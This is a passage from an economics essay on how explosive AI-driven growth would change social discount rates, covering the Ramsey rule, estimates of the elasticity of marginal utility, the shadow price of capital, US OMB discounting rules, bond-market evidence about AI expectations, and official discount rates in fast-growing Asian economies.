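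The discount factor depends on how long such growth lasts. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If growth then returned to normal and consumption stayed 32 percent higher, an extra unit of consumption would, with η at 2, have 57 percent of the value it would have had without AI. Only sustained growth reduces that value to almost nothing. Someone unsure whether a boom will last should average the discount factors for boom and bust, because a single factor calculated from average growth would be too low.

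### Output and consumption

The forecasts above are for growth in total output, whereas g in the Ramsey rule is growth in consumption per person, so population growth has to be subtracted. Investment can make a much larger difference, because people cannot consume the output that goes into data centres and power stations.

If investment takes a share s of output, consumption is (1 − s) times output (counting government services as consumption and ignoring foreign trade). The two grow at the same rate as long as s stays constant, but consumption grows more slowly while s is rising. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, s is 56 percent. Suppose a country with a constant population starts at 25 percent and takes ten years to get there, while output grows at 10 percent a year. The share left for consumption falls from 75 to 44 percent, which takes 5.3 points a year off consumption growth. So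 g is 4.7 percent, and with δ at 1 percent and η at 2 the discount rate is

r = 1 + 2 × 4.7 ≈ 10 percent,

instead of 21 percent. An extra unit of consumption at the end of the decade is worth 0.36 units today rather than 0.12.

If the country made the same shift in five years, consumption would fall slightly each year of the shift, despite the boom, and the discount rate would be just below zero. Once investment's share of output stopped rising, consumption would again grow as fast as output, and the discount rate would rise to 21 percent. A country could avoid some of this delay in consumption growth by borrowing abroad, but the world as a whole could not.

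Average consumption can also rise without most people becoming richer. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises output by 32 percent, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total wages are about 1 percent lower than without AI. The gains go to owners of capital, so people who live on their wages become richer only if they own shares or governments redistribute some of the income.

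Official figures could also understate growth. Households already use AI for things that national accounts barely measure, and Korinek and colleagues leave the value of this use out of their model. If free medical advice or tutoring improved enormously, consumption in the broad sense that the Ramsey rule requires could grow faster than measured output.

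## How quickly extra consumption loses value

If growth reaches 10 percent a year, the discount rate depends mostly on η, the elasticity of marginal utility. Most of the examples so far set η at 2, a common choice, but lower values are easy to defend and give much lower discount rates. The standard utility function has a ceiling only if η is above one.

### What η measures

The exact definition is

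η = −c · u″(c) / u′(c),

where u′(c) is marginal utility and u″(c) is the rate at which marginal utility changes as consumption rises. The minus sign makes η positive. As long as η is constant, a unit of consumption is worth k^(−η) times as much to someone k times richer. With η at 2, a unit for someone seven times richer is worth 1/49 as much.

The table shows what other values imply, again with δ at 1 percent.

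| η | Value of a unit to someone seven times richer | Discount rate at 10% growth | Weight of an extra unit after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 6% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.054 | 16% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 21% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 31% | 0.002 |

Even if η is 1, a project must earn 11 percent a year to be worth making, so the argument against sacrificing to enrich later people does not require η to be above 1. If η is 0.5, however, an ordinary investment earning 7 percent would be worth making.

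A proportional gain is worth less to a richer person when η is above 1 and more when η is below 1. For someone seven times richer, one percent of consumption is seven times as many units. Compared with its value to the poorer person, that one percent is worth a seventh as much when η is 2, the same when η is 1, and 2.6 times as much when η is 0.5. If better soil raised consumption by one percent in every future year, growth would not reduce the value of the later gains when η is 1.

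One way to find your own η is to imagine carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. Greaves gives the formula for this test, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. If L is the largest share you would accept losing on the way, and c₁ and c₂ are what the poorer and richer person consume, then

η = ln(1 − L) / ln(c₁/c₂).

Suppose one person has £50,000 and another has £20,000. Being willing to lose up to 40 percent of the money in a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one implies an η of about 0.55, while 60 percent implies 1 and 80 percent implies about 1.75. But someone who would accept an 80 percent loss here should also accept losing 97 percent when the richer person has seven times as much as the poorer one. If she finds that excessive, either her η is not constant or she cares about something besides total wellbeing.

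### Risk, inequality and time

In the standard model, η also measures how much people dislike risk. Greaves compares a certain $100 with an even chance of $50 or $150. If these amounts are a person's whole consumption, the gamble is worth the same to that person as a certain $87 when η is 1, $75 when it is 2 and $67 when it is 3. The same η measures aversion to inequality between people alive today, as in the bucket test, and aversion to uneven consumption over time, which the Ramsey rule uses.

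It is not obvious that these attitudes should match. Greaves points out that poverty can hurt partly because poor people compare themselves with richer neighbours or are shut out of social life. These harms are a reason to dislike inequality among contemporaries, but nobody today suffers from being poorer than the people of 2046. So someone could reasonably favour steep taxes on the rich and still use a low η for discounting.

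Gollier connects attitudes to risk and inequality through a veil of ignorance, where you choose a policy without knowing whether you will live in the poorer generation or the richer one. Inequality between the generations is then a gamble over your own consumption, so you should dislike it as much as any other gamble of the same size. This is a good reason to use one number for both attitudes, if we accept that impartial choice works this way.

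Other models allow the numbers to differ. The best known, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989, separates risk from time. In a version with just two dates, we first replace the possible levels of future consumption with the certain level, m, that the person would accept instead. This uses her attitude to risk, η_R. We then weigh m against present consumption using her attitude to unevenness over time, η_T. With present consumption equal to 1 and δ at zero, the value today of a certain extra unit later is

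R = m^(η_R − η_T) · E[c^(−η_R)],

where E means the average over possible outcomes. When the two attitudes are equal, this is the average of the ordinary discount factors.

Suppose there is an even chance that in twenty years people will be 7.4 times richer or no richer at all. With η_R and η_T both at 2, an extra unit of consumption in twenty years has a weight of 0.51. Raising only η_R to 4 increases the weight to 0.79, because the extra unit insures against the boom never coming. Raising only η_T to 3 reduces it to 0.29, because the person is less willing to add to a future that may be richer. If a single number replaces both, raising it from 2 to 4 leaves the weight at about 0.50, because the two effects almost cancel.

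When growth is certain, m equals c and the formula becomes R = c^(−η_T), so attitudes to risk make no difference. For people who are confident of explosive growth, evidence about saving is therefore more relevant than evidence about insurance or gambling.

### Estimates from taxes, saving and insurance

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, compared several ways of inferring η from what people and governments do. They made all but one of the estimates themselves.

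| Evidence | Estimate of η | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax at different earnings, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax on the average wage since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Saving and interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Spending on food | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Reported life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 |

The tax estimates assume that governments try to make every taxpayer lose the same amount of wellbeing. Under the standard utility function, this implies

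η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

For somebody who pays 20 percent of her income in tax, and 30 percent on the last pound, the method gives an η of 1.6. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so η is 1, and every progressive tax gives a value above 1. That makes the method a poor test of whether η is above 1, because governments could have other reasons for progressive taxes. Greaves reports that British tax policy implied an η of 1.97 in 1973–74 but only 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s. Governments had changed their minds about taxes, but the effect of money on wellbeing is unlikely to have changed so much.

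The saving estimate uses the Ramsey rule to infer η from how consumption growth responds to interest rates. If people plan their consumption as the rule describes, it grows at (r − δ)/η, so a one-point rise in the interest rate makes it grow 1/η points faster. Groom and Maddison found a response of 0.63 points in British data from 1975 to 2011, which implies an η of about 1.6. This method is based directly on choices over time, but it assumes that households can borrow and lend freely.

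Published estimates of this response are also biased. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discarded negative or statistically insignificant results. This raised the average response by about 0.5, which makes η look too low. After Havranek's correction, the average response in studies of whole economies was zero. Taken literally, that would make η infinite, so we can probably learn very little about marginal utility from data on national consumption.

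The insurance estimate relies on insurers charging more than they expect to pay out, which makes it sensible to leave some wealth uninsured. In the model that Groom and Maddison used, the uninsured share is the insurer's markup divided by η. With a markup of 50 percent and an η of 2.19, people would leave 23 percent uninsured. Other evidence about risk gives very different answers. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. After correcting for publication bias, they found average risk aversion of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

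Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are and compare their answers with their incomes. Layard and colleagues (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries. They found values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. The method assumes that moving from 4 to 5 on a satisfaction scale is the same increase in satisfaction as moving from 8 to 9. When they allowed for one way this assumption could fail, the estimate fell only to 1.24.

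Groom and Maddison pooled the estimates in the table and got an average η of 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. Based on the standard errors, the first tax estimate gets about 85 percent of the weight in this average. Its standard error is small because a single η fits the tax tables well, but that fit doesn't show whether governments aim at equal sacrifice. Without this estimate, the average rises only to 1.60, and the confidence interval still excludes 1.

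Not all the British evidence agrees. *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK* finds an η close to one, using foreign aid, adjusted tax data and proposed fines that rise with income. Atkinson and colleagues found higher values when they asked people hypothetical questions, with medians of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality and 8.8 for unevenness over time. With growth of 10 percent, an η of 8.8 would put the discount rate near 90 percent. Groom and Maddison suspect that the wording of the questions affected the answers.

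Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the more basic objection that choices show which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Take someone who values the even chance of $50 or $150 at $75. Her η may be 2, and she may want the highest average wellbeing. Or her η may be 1, meaning that her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, and she may also dislike gambling with her wellbeing. She would make the same choices in either case. Some philosophers rule out the second explanation by assuming that people should be neutral towards risks to wellbeing. Hammitt shows that saving decisions have the same ambiguity and concludes that we have to choose the weights by judgement.

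This is convincing, so a narrow confidence interval should not reassure us much. The data are still a useful check on the judgement. Someone who proposes an η of 5 for discounting, for instance, should be able to explain why hardly any tax system or satisfaction survey implies a similar value.

### What economists and philosophers choose

In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked experts to make this judgement for horizons of at least a hundred years. They compared the answers of 29 philosophers with those of 197 economists who had answered the same questions earlier. The average η was 1.4 in both groups, although Nesje and colleagues had expected philosophers to choose a higher value because they would be more averse to inequality. The median η was 1.3 for philosophers and 1.0 for economists. The median for pure time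 preference was zero for philosophers and 0.5 percent for economists.

So at least half of the economists who answered chose an η of one or less. The philosophers' figures are uncertain because only 15 philosophers gave numbers, and as few as ten answered some questions. One philosopher gave two values, zero for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5 for everything else, which fits the distinction between harming people and failing to help them.

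Both groups forecast ordinary growth and recommended an average discount rate of 2.27 percent. With growth of 10 percent, the economists' median values would imply a rate of 10.5 percent and the philosophers' a rate of 13 percent. Either rate would rule out most ordinary sacrifices, but both are far below 21 percent. The experts might not accept these rates, because only about a fifth of each group recommended the rate that their own answers implied under the Ramsey rule.

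Values of η between 1 and 2 all seem reasonable, and 1.5 is a fair central choice. At present incomes, η is more likely than not to be above 1, but the evidence does not establish this.

### A ceiling on wellbeing

When η is above one, the standard function c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative and rises towards a ceiling of zero as consumption grows. With η at 2, the function is −1/c, which rises very steeply when people are very poor and is nearly flat close to the ceiling. Each doubling of consumption closes half of the remaining gap, so unlimited consumption would add only twice as much wellbeing as doubling what a person consumes now.

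With η at 1.5, each doubling of consumption closes 29 percent of the gap between utility and its ceiling. With η at 1, utility is a logarithmic function of consumption. Its graph also keeps getting flatter, but it has no ceiling because every doubling adds the same amount. With η at 0.5, each doubling adds 41 percent more utility than the one before.

Measuring how close a person already is to the ceiling requires a starting point, because with η above one the utility function has no lowest value. The table uses bare subsistence, which it assumes costs 800 dollars a year. For someone who consumes 40,000 dollars a year, it shows how much of the distance from subsistence to the ceiling she has covered, and how much she would cover if she became richer.

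| η | Today | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 96% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

With η at 2, she already has nearly all the benefit that consumption can give her, so it would make little sense for her to run a serious risk of death to become a hundred times richer. With η at 1.1, the benefit still has a ceiling, but it is so distant that the function behaves much like a logarithm at any income she is likely to have. Whether η is slightly above or slightly below one therefore matters little compared with whether it is 1.1 or 2.

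The ceiling applies to the wellbeing one person gets from consumption in one year. Total wellbeing can still grow if people live longer or there are more of them.

### Incomes ten or a hundred times higher

All of these estimates come from people with incomes close to today's. Equitable Growth (2025), a policy article on giving poorer people more weight in government decisions, warns that researchers know little about marginal utility outside a range of about $14,000 to $140,000 a year, measured after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. If incomes grew 10 percent a year, someone who now has $40,000 would rise above this range in about 13 years.

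Some evidence supports using the same η at higher incomes. Layard and colleagues found similar values in different subgroups of the population, and Groom and Maddison's tax data include earnings of up to £1.94 million. Twenty years of growth at 10 percent would give the average person in a rich country about the income of a well-paid surgeon today. We can see how such people live, and an extra hundred dollars makes little difference to most of them. A hundredfold increase is harder to judge from people alive today, because the few who have such incomes spend some of their money on other people's time, which not everybody can do at once.

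There is also some evidence that η falls as people get richer. Havránek and Horváth (2014) found that households in rich countries shift more of their consumption between years when expected returns change, and they found the same pattern in studies of rich households. In the standard model, a stronger response means a lower η. But rich households can also borrow more easily and are more likely to own shares, so they may simply be better able to act on the same preferences.

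New goods make it harder to extrapolate how quickly extra consumption loses value. An economist studying a farmer in 1750 might have concluded that money loses nearly all its value once a family has enough bread, cloth and candles, because she could not have asked what he would pay for antibiotics, a telephone or a flight to see his daughter. If AI leads to equally important inventions, our own choices may be just as poor a guide to what very rich people could gain from consumption.

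However, the value of an *extra* unit of consumption depends on what the new goods cost. Antibiotics transformed lives, but they are cheap, so someone in a rich country who already has them gains little from another hundred dollars. If the great future inventions are also cheap, later people could be far better off than we are and still have little use for extra consumption from us. But if a treatment that added decades of healthy life cost a million dollars, an extra unit could remain very valuable even at incomes where η = 2 implies it is worth almost nothing.

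New goods also affect how we measure growth. Greaves describes a method that turns a collection of goods into a single number by calculating how much money would make a person equally well off at fixed prices. At 1750 prices, perhaps no amount of money would have made up for the lack of antibiotics. Measured this way, consumption has grown far more than ordinary statistics show, but each measured unit has added less to wellbeing. A higher g then goes with a different η, so it would be a mistake to combine a growth rate that counts every new invention with an η from ordinary income data.

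To see how much extrapolation matters, suppose that η is 2 until people are five times as rich as today and 1 from then on. With growth of 10 percent and δ at zero, they reach that level after 16 years, and the discount rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. After twenty years, an extra unit of consumption has a weight of 0.027, compared with 0.018 if η had stayed at 2. This hardly changes the case against an endowment. After forty years, the weight is 0.0037 instead of 0.0003, which is eleven times as high but still tiny.

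But if η is 1, wellbeing no longer has a ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The weight of a unit of consumption in twenty years depends only on η at the incomes people pass through by then, whereas a ceiling depends on η at every higher income, including incomes nobody has ever had.

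## Time preference and the return on capital

The foundation's gift to richer people failed the Ramsey test because its investments earned only 5 percent a year. Many governments discount at the return the money could have earned elsewhere instead of using the Ramsey rule. If a flood barrier returns 4 percent a year and uses money that would otherwise have built a factory returning 7 percent, the country would do better with the factory.

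This second rate is the opportunity cost of capital. In a booming economy it could be far above or far below the Ramsey rate, so a project that looks excellent at one rate can look wasteful at the other.

### Why the two rates differ

In a society that saves the right amount, the return on capital equals the Ramsey rate. Suppose capital returns 25 percent a year while the Ramsey rate is 21 percent (with growth at 10 percent, δ at 1 percent and η at 2). Consuming a little less and investing more would then raise total wellbeing, so people should save more. Saving more shifts consumption from now to later, so consumption grows faster and the Ramsey rate rises. It also uses up the most profitable investments, so the return on capital falls. If the two rates met at 23 percent, consumption would be growing at 11 percent a year, and saving slightly more or less would not raise wellbeing further.

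Taxes can prevent this. If the government takes 16 percent of the return on capital, savers who earn 25 percent keep 21 percent. Households that follow the Ramsey rule then have no reason to save more, though the country as a whole still earns 25 percent on every extra unit. Impatience can have the same effect. If people discount their own later wellbeing at 5 percent a year, and we think a government should use 1 percent, they will stop saving while capital still returns four points more than the Ramsey rate we would choose.

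Risk makes the return on capital hard to interpret. Shares earn more than government bonds on average, partly because they lose value in recessions, when people can least afford it. A flood barrier that works equally well in good years and bad ones doesn't have this drawback, so it need not match the average return on shares. Average profits can also mislead, because a firm with few competitors may earn 25 percent on its existing factories by charging high prices, while another factory would earn much less. Its average profit then overstates what the economy loses if the firm builds one factory fewer.

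### The shadow price of capital

Suppose a government can spend 100 million dollars on a project that will give people 1,000 million dollars' worth of consumption in ten years. This is a return of 23 percent a year. At the Ramsey rate, the benefit is worth, in millions of today's dollars,

1,000 × e^(−0.21 × 10) ≈ 122,

so the project is worth its cost. At the return on capital, it is worth

1,000 × e^(−0.25 × 10) ≈ 82,

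so it isn't.

The answer depends on where the 100 million comes from. If households pay by consuming less, they give up 100 million of consumption for a benefit worth 122 million, and the government should go ahead. If the money comes out of private investment, the country loses capital that would have grown to 1,218 million in ten years. At the Ramsey rate, that is worth 149 million today, which is more than the project's 122 million.

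Economists call this conversion factor, which is 1.49 in this example, the shadow price of capital. It is the amount of present consumption worth as much as one unit of investment. Once we convert the cost into consumption, we can discount everything at the Ramsey rate. If a share a of the money comes from investment, the project costs 100 × (1 + 0.49a) million in consumption, so it is worthwhile if a is below about 46 percent. A tax on consumer goods would probably meet this condition. Government borrowing might not, because it can push up interest rates and crowd out private investment, although this is less of a concern for a country that can borrow cheaply abroad.

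The figure of 1.49 assumes that investors would have reinvested all their returns for ten years and then consumed everything at once. If they instead reinvest a constant share s of their returns and consume the rest, the shadow price is

(1 − s)ρ / (r − sρ),

where ρ is the return on capital and r is the Ramsey rate. If investors consume all their returns, the shadow price is 25/21, or 1.19, and the project is worthwhile even if all the money comes from investment. If they reinvest 40 percent, it is 1.36 and the project fails. As the reinvested share approaches 84 percent, the shadow price rises without limit, because the capital then grows almost as fast as the value of each later unit falls. The same factor applies to any part of the project's benefit that people reinvest.

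The shadow price can also be below one. Suppose software drives growth of 10 percent a year while additional capital earns only 10 percent. Each unit invested for ten years, with returns reinvested, is then worth 0.33 units of present consumption. A public project that returned 15 percent would turn 100 million into 448 million over the same period, which is worth 55 million today. The government should fund the project from private investment, which costs 33 million in consumption terms, but not by asking households to consume less, which costs the full 100 million. If it discounted at the 10 percent return on capital, it would approve the project even when households funded it, and so impose the kind of sacrifice that is unjustified according to the argument about richer descendants.

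### Investing the money and handing it over

Another argument for using the return on capital doesn't depend on δ or η. Suppose we want to help people ten years from now and capital returns 25 percent a year. If we put the 100 million in a fund, they would get 1,218 million, whereas the public project would give them only 1,000 million at the same cost to us. They would prefer the fund, and so should we, however much or little we care about them.

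But the fund helps later people only if somebody sets it up. If a government rejects the project because capital returns 25 percent, and taxpayers then spend the 100 million on themselves, people in ten years receive nothing. The choice in that case was between 100 million of consumption now and 1,000 million later, and on the Ramsey test the project should have gone ahead.

A later government might also empty the fund. If the chance of that is 3 percent each year, the fund will pay out about 900 million on average, less than the project would provide. A flood barrier can fail too, but a government can't spend it. Cowen doubts that the money stolen in 1850 would have reached the victim's descendants, and the same doubt applies to public funds.

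Finally, money must be able to replace the benefit. Suppose we can spend 100 million to save a wetland, and people at today's incomes would want 200 million to make up for losing it. If growth is 10 percent, η is 2, and the wetland still matters as much to people's wellbeing, they will want about 1,478 million in ten years. The fund would not cover that, so we should save the wetland. If the sum they wanted rose by only 10 percent a year, it would be 544 million, and the fund would more than cover it. No sum would make up for some losses, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive one.

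Even when all these conditions hold, the argument only shows *how* to help later people. A fund that earned 10 percent would fail the Ramsey test even if it were the best investment available.

### The American government's two rates

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used both approaches, requiring agencies to calculate results at discount rates of 3 percent and 7 percent. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the first rate represented the social rate of time preference and the second the average pre-tax return on private capital.

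The choice of discount rate makes a large difference over long periods. A benefit of 100 that arrives in thirty years is worth 41 today at 3 percent, 12 at 7 percent, and 0.2 at the Ramsey rate for 10 percent growth.

OMB took the lower rate from the return on safe government bonds, which shows what savers accept for postponing consumption, rather than from estimates of δ and η. An article on the American Economic Association's website defends this use of market data but notes that one common measure of the safe return had been below 3 percent in every quarter since 2003. In its draft revision of April 2023, OMB proposed 1.7 percent. The final version, published that November, set the default at 2.0 percent, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. At that rate, the benefit in thirty years is worth 55 today. The new circular also dropped the 7 percent rate and recommended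 using the shadow price of capital for costs that fall on investment.

The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's 2023 edition of the same comparison notes that it would not cover most other final rules until 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, with its rates of 3 and 7 percent. OMB (2026) updated a separate set of federal discount rates in March for leasing and cost-effectiveness decisions. OMB states that agencies should not use those rates for regulatory analysis or benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

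All these rates assume an economy like that of recent decades. A rate based on recent bond yields would respond to explosive growth only if investors expected it. Governments that have had very fast growth faced the same choice between the two approaches, usually with higher rates.

### Interest rates as evidence about growth

If investors expected explosive growth, their expectations should show up in interest rates years before the growth began. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more, and real interest rates rise. People who expect to die want to save less too, so a growing fear of extinction should also raise rates. If h is the yearly chance of extinction, the interest rate in the simplest model is

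r = δ + h + ηg.

With δ at 1 percent, η at 1 and no extinction risk, Chow and colleagues get an interest rate of 2 percent when growth is 1 percent and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent.

Actual rates are far lower. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent a year. In the essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a very large mistake.

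To test whether expected growth affects interest rates, Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional forecasts of growth and inflation in up to 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, with individual estimates between 0.2 and 1. This supports the direction of the effect, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. An effect of half a point also implies an η of 0.5, much lower than most other evidence suggests, and Chow and colleagues do not put much weight on the exact number. If it held in a boom, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise interest rates by 4 points, instead of the 16 implied by an η of 2, and would still be easy to notice.

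Most of the evidence about death comes from individuals. Chow and colleagues cite research on Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected their families and countries to outlive them, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how people would prepare for extinction.

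Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not *confidently* expect explosive growth or extinction. They are much weaker evidence that investors consider either unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that within thirty years everyone is either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. A thirty-year bond is then worth 10 percent less than it otherwise would be, which raises its yield by

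−ln(0.9) / 30 ≈ 0.35 percentage points a year.

Even a 50 percent chance of a radically different world would add only 2.3 points to long-term yields. These yields change by a few tenths of a point for many ordinary reasons, so we could easily overlook a 10 percent chance.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates further, because people save in case the boom never comes. The standard formula subtracts ½η²v from the interest rate, where v is the variance of yearly consumption growth. If expected growth is 10 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points and η is 2, the interest rate falls by 8 points, from 21 to 13 percent.

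Growth might also not make extra consumption much less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept an important version of this point, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. If new goods keep an extra dollar valuable, people who expect to be rich have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because a boom that makes everyone richer doesn't change their relative positions. In both cases, interest rates could stay low even if everyone expected explosive growth, and the case against sacrificing for richer descendants would be much weaker.

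High growth expectations among people who work in technology have so far had little visible effect on interest rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why.

### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, such as ageing populations and government borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields changed around the release of new AI models. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. If new models made investors expect faster growth, the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

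Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models. For some maturities, the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to the models. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with what they would have found using random dates in the same years. The fall was statistically significant for many maturities and did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

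They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. A release counted as good news about AI progress if the forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved earlier, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around good news but did not rise around bad news. This may be because even the "bad" releases were mildly good news on other questions about AI's capabilities.

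Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth when AI improved. With η at 2, the simplest model in the paper implies that each release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by an average of 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. If the effect on growth lasted, thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by almost 1.5 points, which is most of the normal US growth rate. It is hard to believe that investors concluded this from good news about AI.

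Other explanations are more plausible. Better AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of people who hold safe bonds. It could also send more money to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, and their demand for safe assets would push yields down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also challenges the pessimistic reading. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a version of its argument in which investors expect AI to improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow more cheaply.

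According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anybody can download. That difference is hard to explain by the pace of AI improvement alone.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. Their results support this but don't show what growth rate investors expect. The movements are also tiny compared with the 16-point increase that the Ramsey rule would predict if growth rose from 2 to 10 percent.

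### Competing for a share of AI wealth

Interest rates could also rise for reasons that have little to do with people's expected average wealth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI will one day replace all human labour. The income that used to go to workers then goes to households in proportion to their wealth on that day.

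Everybody therefore has an extra reason to build up wealth beforehand. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. More saving would normally push interest rates down, but owning capital now brings a claim on future AI income as well as an ordinary return, so nobody will hold bonds unless they pay enough to make up for lacking that claim. The extra saving does lower the productive return on capital. Because the total amount of AI labour in the model is fixed, households that save more to get ahead cancel out one another's efforts, and all of them consume less in the meantime.

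A government in this economy could make a serious mistake by using the market interest rate as the opportunity cost of public projects. If a project displaces some private capital, the country loses only what that capital would have produced, which is less than the investor would have earned. The rest of the investor's return is income that would otherwise have gone to someone else. So a project that returns 8 percent a year might be better than the investment it displaces, even when interest rates are above 10 percent.

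Maresca's later work gives a very different result for interest rates. In the model he describes in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that shares earn over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen when good news about AI makes shareholders richer but lowers the consumption that buyers of safe bonds expect.

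Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a related reason why returns may differ between assets. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, and Chen reports that they made some minor mathematical errors, so the model is best treated as an illustration. In its main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50 percent, but the typical investor's consumption falls by 25 percent because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Publicly traded AI shares pay off just when she becomes poorer, so she is willing to pay a high price for them and accept a lower average return, much as people accept an average loss when they buy insurance.

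In an economy like the one in Maresca's later model, the choice of discount rate matters a great deal. With δ at 1 percent and η at 2, growth of 11 percent gives a Ramsey rate of 23 percent, while bond yields would suggest a rate near zero. A rate near zero would be far too low for a project that mainly benefits people who own shares, but it could be about right for one that benefits people whose consumption isn't growing.

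## Discount rates used by governments of fast-growing economies

In 2006 people in China could reasonably expect to become several times richer within a generation. If their consumption was growing at about 7 percent a year, the Ramsey rule with δ at 1 percent gave a discount rate of 8 percent for an η of 1 and 15 percent for an η of 2. That year China's National Development and Reform Commission and construction ministry published a manual for appraising public projects. It recommended a discount rate of 8 percent for short and medium-length projects and a lower rate for long ones.

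The official rate was at the bottom of the Ramsey range, but officials did not derive it from the Ramsey rule alone. *Theory and Practice in the Choice of Social Discount Rate* (Zhuang, Liang and colleagues, 2007), a survey for the Asian Development Bank (ADB), reports that the officials combined an estimated time preference rate of 4.5 to 6 percent with an estimated return on capital of 9 to 11 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a weighted average of 8 percent puts 58 percent of the weight on the return on capital.

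### Official rates and growth

The table compares the official discount rates of four Asian countries and Britain with the Ramsey rate, again with δ at 1 percent. The British growth figure is the one its government used. The Asian figures are round-number assumptions for the mid-2000s, so the gaps are approximate.

| Country | Official rate | Main basis | Growth per person | Ramsey rate (η from 1 to 2) | Official rate minus Ramsey rate |
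|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2006 | 8% | Return on capital and time preference | 7% | 8–15% | 0 to −7 points |
| India, 2007 | 12% | Return on capital | 5% | 6–11% | +6 to +1 |
| Philippines, 2007 | 15% | Return on capital | 3% | 4–7% | +11 to +8 |
| South Korea, 2008 | 5.5% | Time preference | 3% | 4–7% | +1.5 to −1.5 |
| Britain, 2003 | 3.5% | Time preference | 2.1% | 3.1–5.2% | +0.4 to −1.7 |

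China was growing faster than India or the Philippines but used a lower rate than either. The Ramsey rule would give the Philippine rate only if consumption per person grew by 7 to 14 percent a year. Canada and New Zealand, rich countries with modest growth, discounted at 10 percent, as did Britain in 1969. All of them based their rates on the return on capital, which can be high even in a country that is hardly growing.

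Britain began basing its discount rate on time preference in the 1980s. France, Italy and Spain also used this approach. Most of the governments that did so had slow-growing economies, so the growth term was too small to produce a very high rate. Britain's 2003 rate, for example, assumed 1.5 percent for pure time preference, an η of about 1 and growth of 2.1 percent. With growth of 10 percent, the same calculation would have given 11.5 percent.

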